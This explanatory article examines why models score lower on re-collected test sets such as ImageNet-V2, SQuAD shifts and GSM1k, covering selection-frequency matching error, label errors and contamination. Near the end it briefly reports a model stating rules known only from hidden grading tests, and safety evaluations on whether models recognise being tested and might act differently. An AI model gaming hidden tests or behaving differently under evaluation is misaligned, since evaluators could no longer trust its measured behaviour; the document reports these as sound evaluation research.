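Both averages also rose, which suggests that the two groups of workers behaved differently. Engstrom and colleagues accepted only workers with a good record, paid about twice as much per grid and shuffled the images for each worker. They argue that these changes should affect old and new images about equally, since workers couldn't tell which set an image came from. That is plausible, but some doubt remains about comparing the two columns.

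They therefore also looked for the error in the original votes, where the workers were the same throughout. One test varied the number of votes. They reweighted the Flickr candidates to match ImageNet's selection frequencies, using either five or ten votes per image, and compared accuracy with the original ImageNet:

| Votes per image used for matching | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|
| None (all candidates, unmatched) | 20.8 points |
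| 5 | about 14 points |
| 10 | about 12 points |

If votes measured selection frequency exactly, five would work as well as ten. The drop was still shrinking at ten votes, so more votes would probably have reduced it further.

In another test, they repeated the matching with five votes per candidate and used the remaining votes to check the result. The votes used for matching overstated the chosen images' selection frequency by 2 to 3 points. In one version, the chosen images averaged 71% on the votes used for matching, the same as ImageNet, but 69% on the remaining votes.

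They also used four of the spare votes to filter the pool, removing every candidate that fewer than two of the four workers had ticked, and then matched the rest to ImageNet as before. The new set had almost the same measured selection frequency as one drawn from the full pool, but accuracy was about 3 points higher. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because filtering the pool should make little difference to accuracy if the matching works.

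The size of the error in the original data is less certain. In the held-out votes, the average selection frequency of the matched images was only 1 to 2 points below ImageNet's, compared with 4.5 points in the new measurement. But these averages depend on the workers as well as the images. If half of the workers ticked nothing, every selection frequency would halve, and so would the difference between the sets, even though the images would be just as hard for a model. Engstrom and colleagues say the original data contain too few votes per image to estimate the corrected accuracy properly.

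A replication can turn out harder for reasons other than noisy votes. Recht and colleagues also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, whose images come from a larger collection sorted by search keyword. They matched the new images to the old by keyword, so that "airplane", for example, had the same share of stealth bombers. They knew each image's keyword exactly, so the error from noisy votes could not arise. Models' accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. Matching controls only for the property used, and photographs with the same keyword can differ in many other ways.

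### How to match without this error

A builder should show old and new items to the same annotators, in the same batch and in random order. Otherwise a difference in selection frequency could come from stricter or more tired annotators. This does mean that annotators spend part of their time on items that already have labels. In the grids Engstrom and colleagues used, old images took up 10 of the 48 places. They needed about 1,000 grids with 40 workers each and paid each worker 20 to 23 cents per grid, for a total of roughly $8,000 to $9,200 before the platform's fees.

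The builder should also match on one group of votes and check the result on another. Splitting the existing votes requires no new ones but makes the matching worse, as the larger drop with five votes shows. It is better to collect more votes after the matching, and only for the chosen items. For ImageNet-V2, this would have meant new votes on 10,000 images instead of 208,145, plus a sample of old images for comparison. If the builder then replaces items based on the new votes, those votes become part of the selection, and another check requires fresh ones.

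Such a check can detect the error but doesn't remove it. Comparing whole distributions also takes more votes than comparing averages. Two sets can have the same average selection frequency while one has far more very easy and very hard images, and one additional vote per image isn't enough to detect this.

Adding annotators reduces the error itself, but slowly. In the simple model with *a* = *b* = 2, the average true frequency falls short of the target by 0.029 with 10 annotators and by 0.009 with 40. Reducing the shortfall to 0.001 would take almost 400 annotators, and the cost rises in proportion to their number. If each grid held 42 of ImageNet-V2's candidate images, collecting ten votes per image at the original rate of 10 cents per grid cost about $5,000. Collecting forty votes per image at 20 cents per grid would cost about $40,000.

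The experiment with the better pool suggests a cheaper approach. A few annotators can first remove the obviously unsuitable candidates. The builder then discards their votes and spends the rest of the budget on new votes for the remaining candidates. This smaller pool will resemble the old dataset more closely, so the same amount of noise does less harm.

Finally, the builder can model the noise that is left. Engstrom and colleagues did this in two ways. The jackknife, a standard statistical method, recalculates a model's accuracy on the matched data with each annotator left out in turn. Since removing an annotator makes the error slightly larger, the change shows roughly how large the error is:

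estimated error = (*n* − 1) × (average accuracy with one annotator left out − accuracy with all *n*)

Subtracting this estimated error from the measured accuracy gives a corrected figure. The imaginary classifier above scores 57.1% on a set matched with ten annotators and 56.9% on one matched with nine. The estimated error is about −2.0 points, so the corrected accuracy is 59.1%, much closer to the true 60%. The jackknife needs no new votes, but it removes only the part of the error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and its estimates can be unstable when there are few annotators.

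The other method estimates the distribution of true selection frequencies directly. Engstrom and colleagues fitted a mixture of three beta distributions to the votes for each dataset, treating each vote as a random draw in which the probability of a tick is the image's true selection frequency. They then estimated how a model's accuracy depends on true frequency, and averaged that accuracy over ImageNet's distribution of true frequencies. The results were similar when they used fewer annotators or a more flexible mixture. But the method assumes that all annotators are equally inclined to tick an image, and some tick more freely than others. Engstrom and colleagues expect that allowing for this would explain more of the drop.

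Both methods correct a model's score and leave the images unchanged. Anyone who tests a model on the published images will still get the uncorrected drop, so the builder should publish the individual votes along with the images.

Dataset creators can spare later researchers most of the work of matching. Recht and colleagues recommend keeping an additional test set from the original collection hidden for several years. If the creators choose it at random, its images will differ from the public ones only by chance, so no matching will be necessary. The creators have to plan for this from the start and can't use the hidden images in the meantime.

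## What explains the ImageNet-V2 accuracy drop

Noisy votes made ImageNet-V2 harder than ImageNet, but they may not be the only reason models score 11 to 14 points lower on it. Many of the new photographs show several objects but have only one official label, and some labels are wrong. Trained people, however, do equally well on both sets, which seems to conflict with the idea that the new images are harder.

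### How much the matching error explains

Engstrom and colleagues estimated how well models would do on ImageNet-V2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy images in ImageNet-V2 right and 50% of the hard ones, and the set contains equal numbers of each. Its accuracy is 70%. If three quarters of ImageNet's images are easy, reweighting ImageNet-V2 to match raises the model's accuracy to 80%. If the model scores 83% on ImageNet, 10 points of the 13-point drop come from the mix of easy and hard images, and 3 points remain.

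In general, the drop is the sum of three differences:

drop = (*A_old* − *A_adj*) + (*A_adj* − *A_new*) + (*A_new* − *A_sample*)

Here *A_old* is accuracy on ImageNet, *A_adj* is accuracy on the reweighted new images, *A_new* is accuracy on an unlimited supply of images collected the way ImageNet-V2 was, and *A_sample* is accuracy on ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images.

- *A_old* − *A_adj* is the bias-corrected gap, which selection frequency cannot explain.
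- *A_adj* − *A_new* is the selection gap, which comes only from the difference in selection frequency.
- *A_new* − *A_sample* is the sampling term, which Engstrom and colleagues treat as zero because 10,000 images leave little room for chance.

The difficulty is estimating *A_adj*, since nobody can observe true selection frequencies. The simplest method uses the observed votes, of which Engstrom and colleagues had collected 40 per image:

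*A_adj* ≈ Σ P(correct | new image with *k* votes) × P(old image has *k* votes), summed over *k* from 0 to 40

Weighting images by their observed votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. But this is again matching on a noisy measure, so some of the original error remains. When Engstrom and colleagues used more votes per image, the adjusted accuracy rose for every model, as we would expect if noise was still lowering it.

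The jackknife reduced the drop further, to 4.6 points. It assumes that the error shrinks exactly in proportion to 1/*n*, which is not quite true, and the discrepancy probably makes even this correction too small.

The last method starts from the beta mixtures fitted to each dataset's votes, which give *p_old*(*s*) and *p_new*(*s*), the distributions of true selection frequency *s*. Engstrom and colleagues also needed *g*(*s*), a model's accuracy on new images with true frequency *s*. For this they used a cubic spline, a smooth curve made by joining short cubic pieces, and chose the one that best reproduced how often the model was correct on images with each number of votes:

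P(correct and *k* votes) = ∫ *g*(*s*) × P(*k* | *s*) × *p_new*(*s*) d*s*

Averaging the same curve over the old images gives the adjusted accuracy:

*A_adj* = ∫ *g*(*s*) × *p_old*(*s*) d*s*

| Method | Selection gap | Drop that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 11.7 |
| Observed votes | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Jackknife | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Beta mixture and spline | 8.1 | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

By the last estimate, the difference in selection frequency accounts for about 70% of the drop. All three estimates rely on the new votes, but the original votes are consistent with these estimates. Reweighting the whole Flickr pool with ten original votes per image reduced its drop from 20.8 to 12.2 points. Reweighting ImageNet-V2 with ten of the new votes per image reduced its drop from 11.7 to 7.3 points. If full correction would leave a drop of 3.6 points in both cases, ten votes removed about half of the drop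 above that level each time (8.6 of 17.2 points and 4.4 of 8.1).

Engstrom and colleagues give several reasons why the 3.6 estimate might be wrong. One is that the model ignores differences in how readily annotators tick images. Another is that the standards for ticking an image may have changed in the years between the two collections. All the images have satisfied recent workers, but the old ones also satisfied the original workers. If the original workers were stricter about, say, half-hidden objects, the old images would be easier in a way that new votes cannot fully measure. Finally, the beta mixture or the spline might have the wrong shape, which could make the estimate too high or too low, although more flexible mixtures gave similar results.

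### What this does to the argument about overfitting

Newer models improved more on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, the opposite of what we would expect if models had overfitted to ImageNet's particular images through years of reuse. Among the models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, the weakest model's accuracy fell from 63.1% on ImageNet to 48.3% on ImageNet-V2, a drop of 14.8 points, while the strongest model's fell from 85.5% to 75.1%, a drop of 10.4. Across all the models, each additional point on ImageNet came with 1.13 points on ImageNet-V2 (±0.05).

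After the correction for selection frequency, the slope of ImageNet-V2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy was 1.01 (±0.09), so better models no longer had a clearly smaller drop. Their smaller drop before the correction had therefore come largely from ImageNet-V2's surplus of hard images, on which weak models do especially badly.

This removes a piece of evidence against overfitting but adds none for it. A slope of 1 still means that progress on the old images carries over fully to new ones, but the margin of error now includes slopes as low as 0.92, at which 10 points of progress on ImageNet would bring only 9.2 on new images. Overfitting that affects all models equally also wouldn't change the slope, because it would lower every new score by the same amount. Any such effect is part of the remaining 3.6 points, along with the effects of every other difference between the sets. To isolate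 it, researchers would need fresh images from ImageNet's original collection, and no such set was available.

### Several right answers for one image

ImageNet gives a photograph of a laptop on a desk only one label, so a model that names the other object is marked wrong, as with the banana on a table in ObjectNet. If ImageNet-V2 contains more photographs like this, models will score lower on it even though they recognise objects just as well.

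*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the drop occurs mainly because more of the ImageNet-V2 images have several valid labels, while the usual scoring accepts only one. About 48% of the ImageNet-V2 images had more than one valid label, compared with about 16% of the original ImageNet images. The 315 models tested lost between 6 and 14 points under the usual scoring. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point.

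However, the two figures come from different annotation procedures. For the old images, Anzaku and colleagues used ReaL, a 2020 relabelling in which people judged up to eight labels that a group of models had proposed for each image. The labels for the new images came from their own earlier project, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators chose from 20 proposed labels. More experienced annotators then reviewed 6,425 of the 10,000 images and could add missing labels. The extra suggestions and second review probably helped annotators find more objects in the new images.

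Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, used the same procedure to label ImageNet-V2 and the original ImageNet validation set. In samples of 1,000 images from each, they found multiple valid labels for 34.4% of the ImageNet-V2 images and 30.0% of the originals. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole original validation set from scratch, asking annotators to mark every object that stands out on first viewing. By that standard, a third of the original images have multiple labels.

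| Who labelled the images | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL for the old images, Anzaku and colleagues for the new | 16% | 48% |
| Shankar and colleagues, both sets | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| Volkov and colleagues, old images only | 33.3% | – |

Changing the labelling procedure therefore doubles the share of old images with several labels, while applying one procedure to both sets gives a difference of only 4.4 points. Much of the gap between 16% and 48% is probably an artefact of how these labels were collected, even though they were meant to correct for a collection artefact.

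This artefact also affects the corrected scores. Each extra accepted label gives a model another way to be right, so labelling the new images more generously raises scores on them and shrinks the drop. The comparison also excludes 6.3% of the old images (3,163 of 50,000), because ReaL has no labels for them, but only about 1.3% of the new ones. Images without an agreed label are likely to be hard, so excluding more of them from the old set probably makes it look easier and widens the drop.

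Anzaku and colleagues also report a drop of only 0 to 6 points on a measure of their own, average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA). A model gets as many guesses as the image has valid labels, and ASMA averages the results over groups of images with one label, two labels and so on. But the formula they print cannot have produced their scores. For each image, it counts as correct every one of the 1,000 classes that is in neither the labels nor the guesses. A model that misses an image's only label would be wrong about two classes and right about 998, for a score of 99.8%. Even nine wrong guesses for an image with nine labels would score 98.2%. Yet the ten best models scored between 67% and 75% on a synthetic test set of object cut-outs. The scores must have been calculated differently, so the drop of 0 to 6 points is hard to interpret.

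Shankar and colleagues provide the better evidence on this explanation. Three of them reviewed all 182,597 labels that 72 models had predicted for about 40,000 images from the two datasets, and marked each one as correct or incorrect. When they accepted any correct label, the drop was 5 to 8 points instead of 11 to 14. However, their sample may have included images from the two easier versions of ImageNet-V2 as well as the version matched to the old images, since they had annotated all three.

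Accepting more answers raises both scores, and the gap in points shrinks as scores approach 100%, even if the new images are still harder. Under the usual scoring, the best model that Recht and colleagues tested made 1.6 times as many errors on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet. When Shankar and colleagues accepted any correct label, ResNet-50 still made 1.5 times as many errors on the new images, and the most accurate model in their study made 2.3 times as many. Missing labels make models look worse than they are on both sets, but they do not explain why models make so many more errors on the new images.

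### Wrong labels

Some images lack any correct label, so a model that recognises the object is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 classifiers on both sets and found that all of them got 1,892 of the 50,000 old images (3.8%) and 726 of the 10,000 new ones (7.3%) wrong. According to human relabelling, 61% of these old images and 67% of these new ones had a wrong label.

Multiplying these shares gives a rough estimate of the effect on accuracy. Mislabelled images that all 66 classifiers get wrong make up about 2.3% of ImageNet and 4.8% of ImageNet-V2. They therefore add about 2.5 points to every classifier's drop, through label errors rather than failures of recognition. Correctly labelled images that all the classifiers get wrong add about one more point. Here too, the relabellings came from different teams, but using ReaL for ImageNet lowers the estimate only from 2.5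 to 2.2 points.

Volkov and colleagues estimate the number of wrong labels in ImageNet-V2 from images on which two very different models agree. The models' shared answer conflicted with the official label for 11.2% of such images in ImageNet-V2. In ImageNet, it conflicted with the corrected labels for only 4.7%. They conclude that at least 436 ImageNet-V2 images are mislabelled. The true number could be lower, because the corrected labels allow several answers per image and ImageNet-V2's labels allow only one. Some of the 436 images may have a correct label but also show a second object.

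Wrong labels can also raise scores on the old set. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. Yet EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, agreed with the original labels on 91.3% of the images that contain any ImageNet class. Their breakdown of its answers implies that EVA-02 gave the same wrong label as ImageNet on at least a third of the 4,150 mislabelled images in this group, which added nearly 3 points to its score.

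A classifier can learn such mistakes if the labels of ImageNet's training images also contain them. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 5.1 points higher with the corrected labels than with the original ones, while EVA-02 gained only 0.05. Different workers checked the labels of ImageNet-V2, so having learned ImageNet's mistakes may help a classifier less there. If so, part of the drop occurs because classifiers lose an undeserved advantage they had on the old set. The size of that part is unknown, since the old images' labels alone are not enough to measure how often classifiers repeat the mistakes on the new images.

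### People do equally well on both sets

Shankar and colleagues also measured their own accuracy. Five of them learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes using practice images from the old set and a guide they wrote to the finer distinctions, then labelled 1,000 images from each set, shuffled together. The table shows the percentage of images for which they or a model gave any correct label. AdvProp and FixRes were among the strongest models of the time. "Quick images" are those that took the typical labeller no more than a minute.

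| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Drop | Drop on quick images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Shankar and colleagues found that each person's accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while every model did worse on ImageNet-V2. They conclude that robustness to small distribution shifts is a real problem for neural networks.

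This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that people tick the new images less often, because the two studies gave people different tasks. Crowd workers saw a grid of pictures and ticked only those that seemed to fit one label. Trained labellers chose among 1,000 classes, with a guide and 100 example photographs of each class, and spent up to 40 minutes on a single image. Many crowd workers may not tick an image if the object is small or half-hidden, but someone who studies the image can still recognise it. The scoring also differed. If an image has the wrong official label, crowd workers should leave it unticked, but a trained labeller who names the right object gets full credit.

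The trained labellers seem to have found the new images harder, since they labelled 756 of the old images quickly but only 714 of the new ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in thirty. The models' accuracy drops also shrank by one to two points on the images that were labelled quickly. Both results fit the view that ImageNet-V2 contains more hard images, although the models still lost 4 to 7 points on images that people found easy.

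The labellers' accuracy is also an insensitive measure of difficulty because it was close to 100% and many of their mistakes had little to do with how clear the photograph was. Of the ten images that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Telling similar breeds apart takes expertise, and the labellers had the same expertise for both sets. They scored 97% or more on inanimate objects. By contrast, 19 of the 27 images that all 72 models missed showed objects.

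The human scores call for caution for two reasons. First, each set had only 1,000 images, so a true human drop of about two points could easily go unnoticed. Second, the labellers helped decide which answers counted as correct. After the test, they reviewed their own answers mixed with models' predictions, so that they would not know which were theirs. But a labeller who misjudged an image during the test could misjudge it again in the review, which could hide some human errors on both sets, and more on the harder one.

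Even so, the comparison rules out one explanation for the accuracy drop, that the new photographs are too poor for anyone to recognise. It doesn't show that the models failed *because* the images were new. A model that often misclassifies small or half-hidden objects will do worse on any set that contains more of them, including a selection of hard images from ImageNet itself. Separating the effect of difficulty from that of novelty requires comparing old and new images that are equally hard, as Engstrom and colleagues tried to do.

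### How the explanations fit together

| Correction | Drop before | Drop after | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection frequency (Engstrom and colleagues) | 11.7 | 3.6 ± 1.5 | Workers' standards may differ |
| Any valid label (Anzaku and colleagues) | 6 to 14 | 0 to 11 | Different labelling of each set |
| Any valid label (Shankar and colleagues) | 11 to 14 | 5 to 8 | Unclear version of ImageNet-V2 |

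Equalising selection frequency removes about 8 points of the drop, and accepting any valid label removes about 6 in the study by Shankar and colleagues. The whole drop is only about 12 points, so the two corrections must overlap. Wrong labels are an obvious reason. A mislabelled image gets few ticks, so reweighting by selection frequency reduces its influence, while accepting any valid label gives models credit for the right answer.

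The overlap is probably only partial. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that a photograph of several objects can have a high selection frequency and still be hard for a model to learn. Workers only have to confirm that the image contains the object, while the model has to predict which object the label refers to. Two sets with identical selection frequencies could therefore contain different numbers of such images, and this difference may explain part of the remaining 3.6 points. One could test this by labelling both sets in the same way, accepting any valid label as correct, and comparing accuracy after equalising the selection frequencies.

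Current evidence suggests that most of the drop arose because ImageNet-V2 has harder images and more wrong labels than the ImageNet validation set it was meant to reproduce. When images are matched on selection frequency, the best estimate of the remaining drop is about 3.6 points, and differences in labelling could well explain some of that. The published drop of 11 to 14 points therefore does not measure how much accuracy models lose on new photographs of the same kind, and it is poor evidence that they have overfitted to the old ones.

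Where the drop comes from harder photographs rather than wrong or missing labels, models are making more mistakes, and someone whose own photographs resemble ImageNet-V2 should expect the lower accuracy. Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Even the least affected of the 315 models that Anzaku and colleagues tested lost about 6 percentage points under the usual scoring.

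## New test sets for language models, with a control from the old source

ImageNet-V2 was supposed to contain the same kind of photographs as ImageNet, so most of the accuracy drop on it comes from collecting the data again. Someone who builds a test set from a new source will mistake this drop for an effect of the source. The remedy is to run the new collection procedure on the old source as well.

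### One procedure, four sources

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) presents new test sets for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, including a control drawn from the original source, Wikipedia. Each SQuAD question comes with a Wikipedia passage, and the answer is a stretch of words in that passage. The F1 score here measures how well the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a human answer, from 0 to 100.

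Miller and colleagues built four test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, from Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The Wikipedia articles came from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's builders used, in versions from around June 2016, when SQuAD appeared. In all four sets, they matched passage lengths to SQuAD's. Crowd workers wrote the questions with the original interface, instructions and time limits, and received the original pay, adjusted for inflation.

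The platform used to build SQuAD no longer existed, and workers now handled at most five paragraphs at a time instead of a whole article. Either change from the original procedure could have made the questions harder. But across more than 100 models, scores on the control, the new Wikipedia set, differed from the original SQuAD scores by only 1.5 points on average.

On average, scores fell from SQuAD by 3.8 points on the New York Times set, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Subtracting the control's 1.5-point drop leaves roughly 2, 12 and 16 points attributable to the change of source. The correction makes little difference for Reddit and Amazon, but it removes more than a third of the New York Times drop.

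Miller and colleagues also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 SQuAD questions.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon | Drop from new Wikipedia to Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 0.3 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 | 10.6 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 10.0 |
| BiDAF (AllenNLP) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 20.3 |

People scored 3.0 points lower on Amazon than on SQuAD, but they also scored 2.7 points lower on the control. The switch to reviews therefore lowered human scores by only about 0.3 points, while it lowered the models' scores by 10 points or more.

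### What the control leaves open

Miller and colleagues attribute the drops "purely to changes in the source text", which is nearly right. However, the control rules out only factors that the test sets share, and some other things changed along with the source. For example, the Wikipedia set has about 165 questions per article, while the Amazon set has about five per review.

The questions also changed. In hand-labelled samples of 192 per set, about 20% of the Reddit questions and 19% of the Amazon questions required outside knowledge to connect their wording to the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD and 5% in the control. Miller and colleagues reweighted each model's scores by question type to match the new mix, and found that the change of mix explained virtually none of the drops in score. By the same method, changes in the types of answer, and in how much the question's structure differed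 from that of the answer sentence, explained only a small part. These categories are coarse, however, and one question can be much harder than another of the same type.

Annotators might also agree less about a rambling review than about an encyclopedia article, which would lower both human and model scores. Given the human results, this is unlikely to explain most of the drop, since people's answers were scored the same way as the models'.

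If reviews lead people to ask harder questions, that is arguably part of the source's effect. The control supports the claim that moving to reviews, together with the questions people ask about them, lowers these models' scores by about 16 points. It can't show whether the vocabulary, the spelling or the topics are responsible.

Without a control, even this would be uncertain. Human scores on SQuAD and NewsQA, another reading test, differ by 10 points, but the datasets differ both in their text and in how their builders collected the questions, so either could contribute to the gap.

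The ranking of models was more stable than their scores. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) concludes from these and many other shifts that scores are brittle but the ranking often stays the same. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues compared more than 350 models on 16 datasets. In many cases a model's score on the original distribution alone determined its score on the new one, but models that answered with no task-specific training, or with only a few examples in the prompt, were more robust.

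### Fresh questions in mathematics

SQuAD's builders kept its test answers private. Many later benchmarks are public, and language models train on much of the public web, so a model may have seen the questions and answers before the test. This is called contamination. Researchers often check for it by writing new questions and comparing scores, but a lower score on the new questions has at least three possible explanations, which predict different things:

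| Explanation | What else we would expect |
|---|---|
| Models memorised the old questions | Equally strong models have different drops, and models whose training data predate the benchmark have none |
| The new questions are harder | People and older models also do worse |
| The format changed | The drop shrinks when both sets use the same format |

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tried to rule out the last two. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular public benchmark of school arithmetic from 2021. Writers working without language models each saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote new problems with the same number. A second group solved every problem independently, and the researchers discarded those where the answers disagreed.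 The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, so the researchers also removed some until the answer sizes matched those in GSM8K.

The size of an answer is known exactly, so matching on it avoids the error that noisy votes caused in ImageNet-V2. The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran three checks:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
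- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on data from before 2021, did about equally well on both sets.

The first check is fairly convincing. The second is imprecise. Scores varied by about one problem from person to person, so with 14 people a 10% difference in difficulty could easily go unnoticed. The third is weak because both old models solve very few such problems, so their scores have little room to drop.

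The pattern across models is better evidence. Some lost up to 8 percentage points on GSM1k, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. If the new questions were just harder, models of similar strength would probably all have lost accuracy. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions also tended to have larger drops (squared rank correlation 0.36), as we would expect if those models had memorised some of the questions. Changing the prompt, or having people extract the answers from badly formatted responses, did not change the general pattern.

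A model with no drop could still have seen the old questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and its makers probably hadn't cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. Models with large drops could also solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

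Test sets matched on steps and answer sizes can still differ in other ways, such as their mix of topics. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, removed questions from overrepresented topics in existing benchmarks. Accuracy changed substantially on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, and much less on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy could therefore drop on a new test set with a different mix of topics, even if each topic were as easy as before.

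### Memorised answers and changed tasks

Memorisation of a test can sometimes be observed directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave base models, which have had only the first stage of training, a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test and their answers, none of which were in its input. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test questions word for word, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%.

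Difficulty cannot explain this, so it is much stronger evidence of contamination than a drop in score. But it doesn't show how many points the contamination was worth. Marking every reproduced question as wrong lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%, which implies that the model answered about 92% of the reproduced questions correctly and about 86% of the others:

reproduced: (91.2 − 17.2) / 80.1 ≈ 0.92

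others: 17.2 / (100 − 80.1) ≈ 0.86

The score of 17.2% therefore greatly underestimates the model's ability. The gap of 6 points could understate the benefit, since the model may have memorised many of the other questions without reproducing them exactly.

The same paper compares 89 software tasks with modified versions from MaxxBench, a benchmark that changes the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. Because each new task is based on an old one, the two sets have the same mix of topics. But an added requirement can make a task harder, and the paper reports no check of difficulty with people or older models, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from familiarity with the original tasks.

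A further test on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for AI agents, gives more specific evidence. While working on 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests. Its predecessor did so on only one. When asked in a separate test to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Vocal ranges are partly a textbook convention, so a model might guess some of them, but the difference between the two models is harder to explain by guessing.

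### Questions split by date

An easier way to look for contamination is to sort existing questions by date. A model can't have trained on questions published after its training data ends (the cutoff), so if it does worse on those, it may have memorised some of the earlier ones. But the later questions might just be harder.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), every agent did worse at replicating more recent papers. The paper offers two explanations: models have seen less about recent work in training, and recent work uses more computing power and is harder to scale down. Both factors change together over time, so comparing results by year can't separate their effects.

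One solution is to compare models with different training cutoffs. Harder questions in a given month should lower every model's score for that month, whereas memorization should make each model's score fall after its own cutoff. Another solution is to ask about the same material in two ways, so that any change in the material affects both.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, used both. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, with roughly equal numbers per month. They tested eight models, two from each of four families, with different cutoffs. Accuracy averaged 2.2 points *higher* on questions from papers published after a model's cutoff.

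They also removed key terms from the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill in the blanks. A language model graded the answers, and accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff. On similar questions from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. The question format could therefore determine whether a drop appears, even with the same source papers.

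A third experiment used multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. A language model reworded each question but kept the options and the answer. If rewording makes old and new questions harder or easier by the same amount, then

effect of familiar wording ≈ drop on original questions − drop on reworded questions

| | Drop after cutoff, original | Drop after cutoff, reworded | Difference |
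|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | −2.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

(The differences use unrounded figures.) The 5 points that remain for GPT-4o-mini may not come from contamination or difficulty, because a model can't be expected to know about events after its training data ends. Questions about mathematics or code avoid this problem. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with dated problems. Rewriting 400 problems so that the same solutions still worked removed the drop.

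The absence of a drop does not prove that the data were clean. Zhang, Dev and colleagues also studied 40 papers known to be in one open model's training data, and estimated which training documents most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. Generated questions can therefore fail to show that a model has seen the source. The researchers also suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make later questions easier and could hide a drop.

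*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a stricter standard for comparing old and new questions. Someone who sees only the text of a question should be unable to tell which set it came from. Splits by date fail this test because topics and vocabulary change, and comparisons between different websites also fail it. GSM1k comes close, since people could barely tell its problems from the original ones. Only random assignment meets the standard exactly, for example when a builder keeps a random part of the original questions hidden.

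### Recognising a test by its format

Some safety evaluations test whether a model can tell that it is being evaluated, because a model that recognises a test might behave differently in ordinary use. Researchers often study this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. The probe's examples of evaluation usually come from benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice questions, and its examples of ordinary use come from chat logs. The probe can then separate the two by detecting lettered answer options, even if it has no information about whether the model is being tested.

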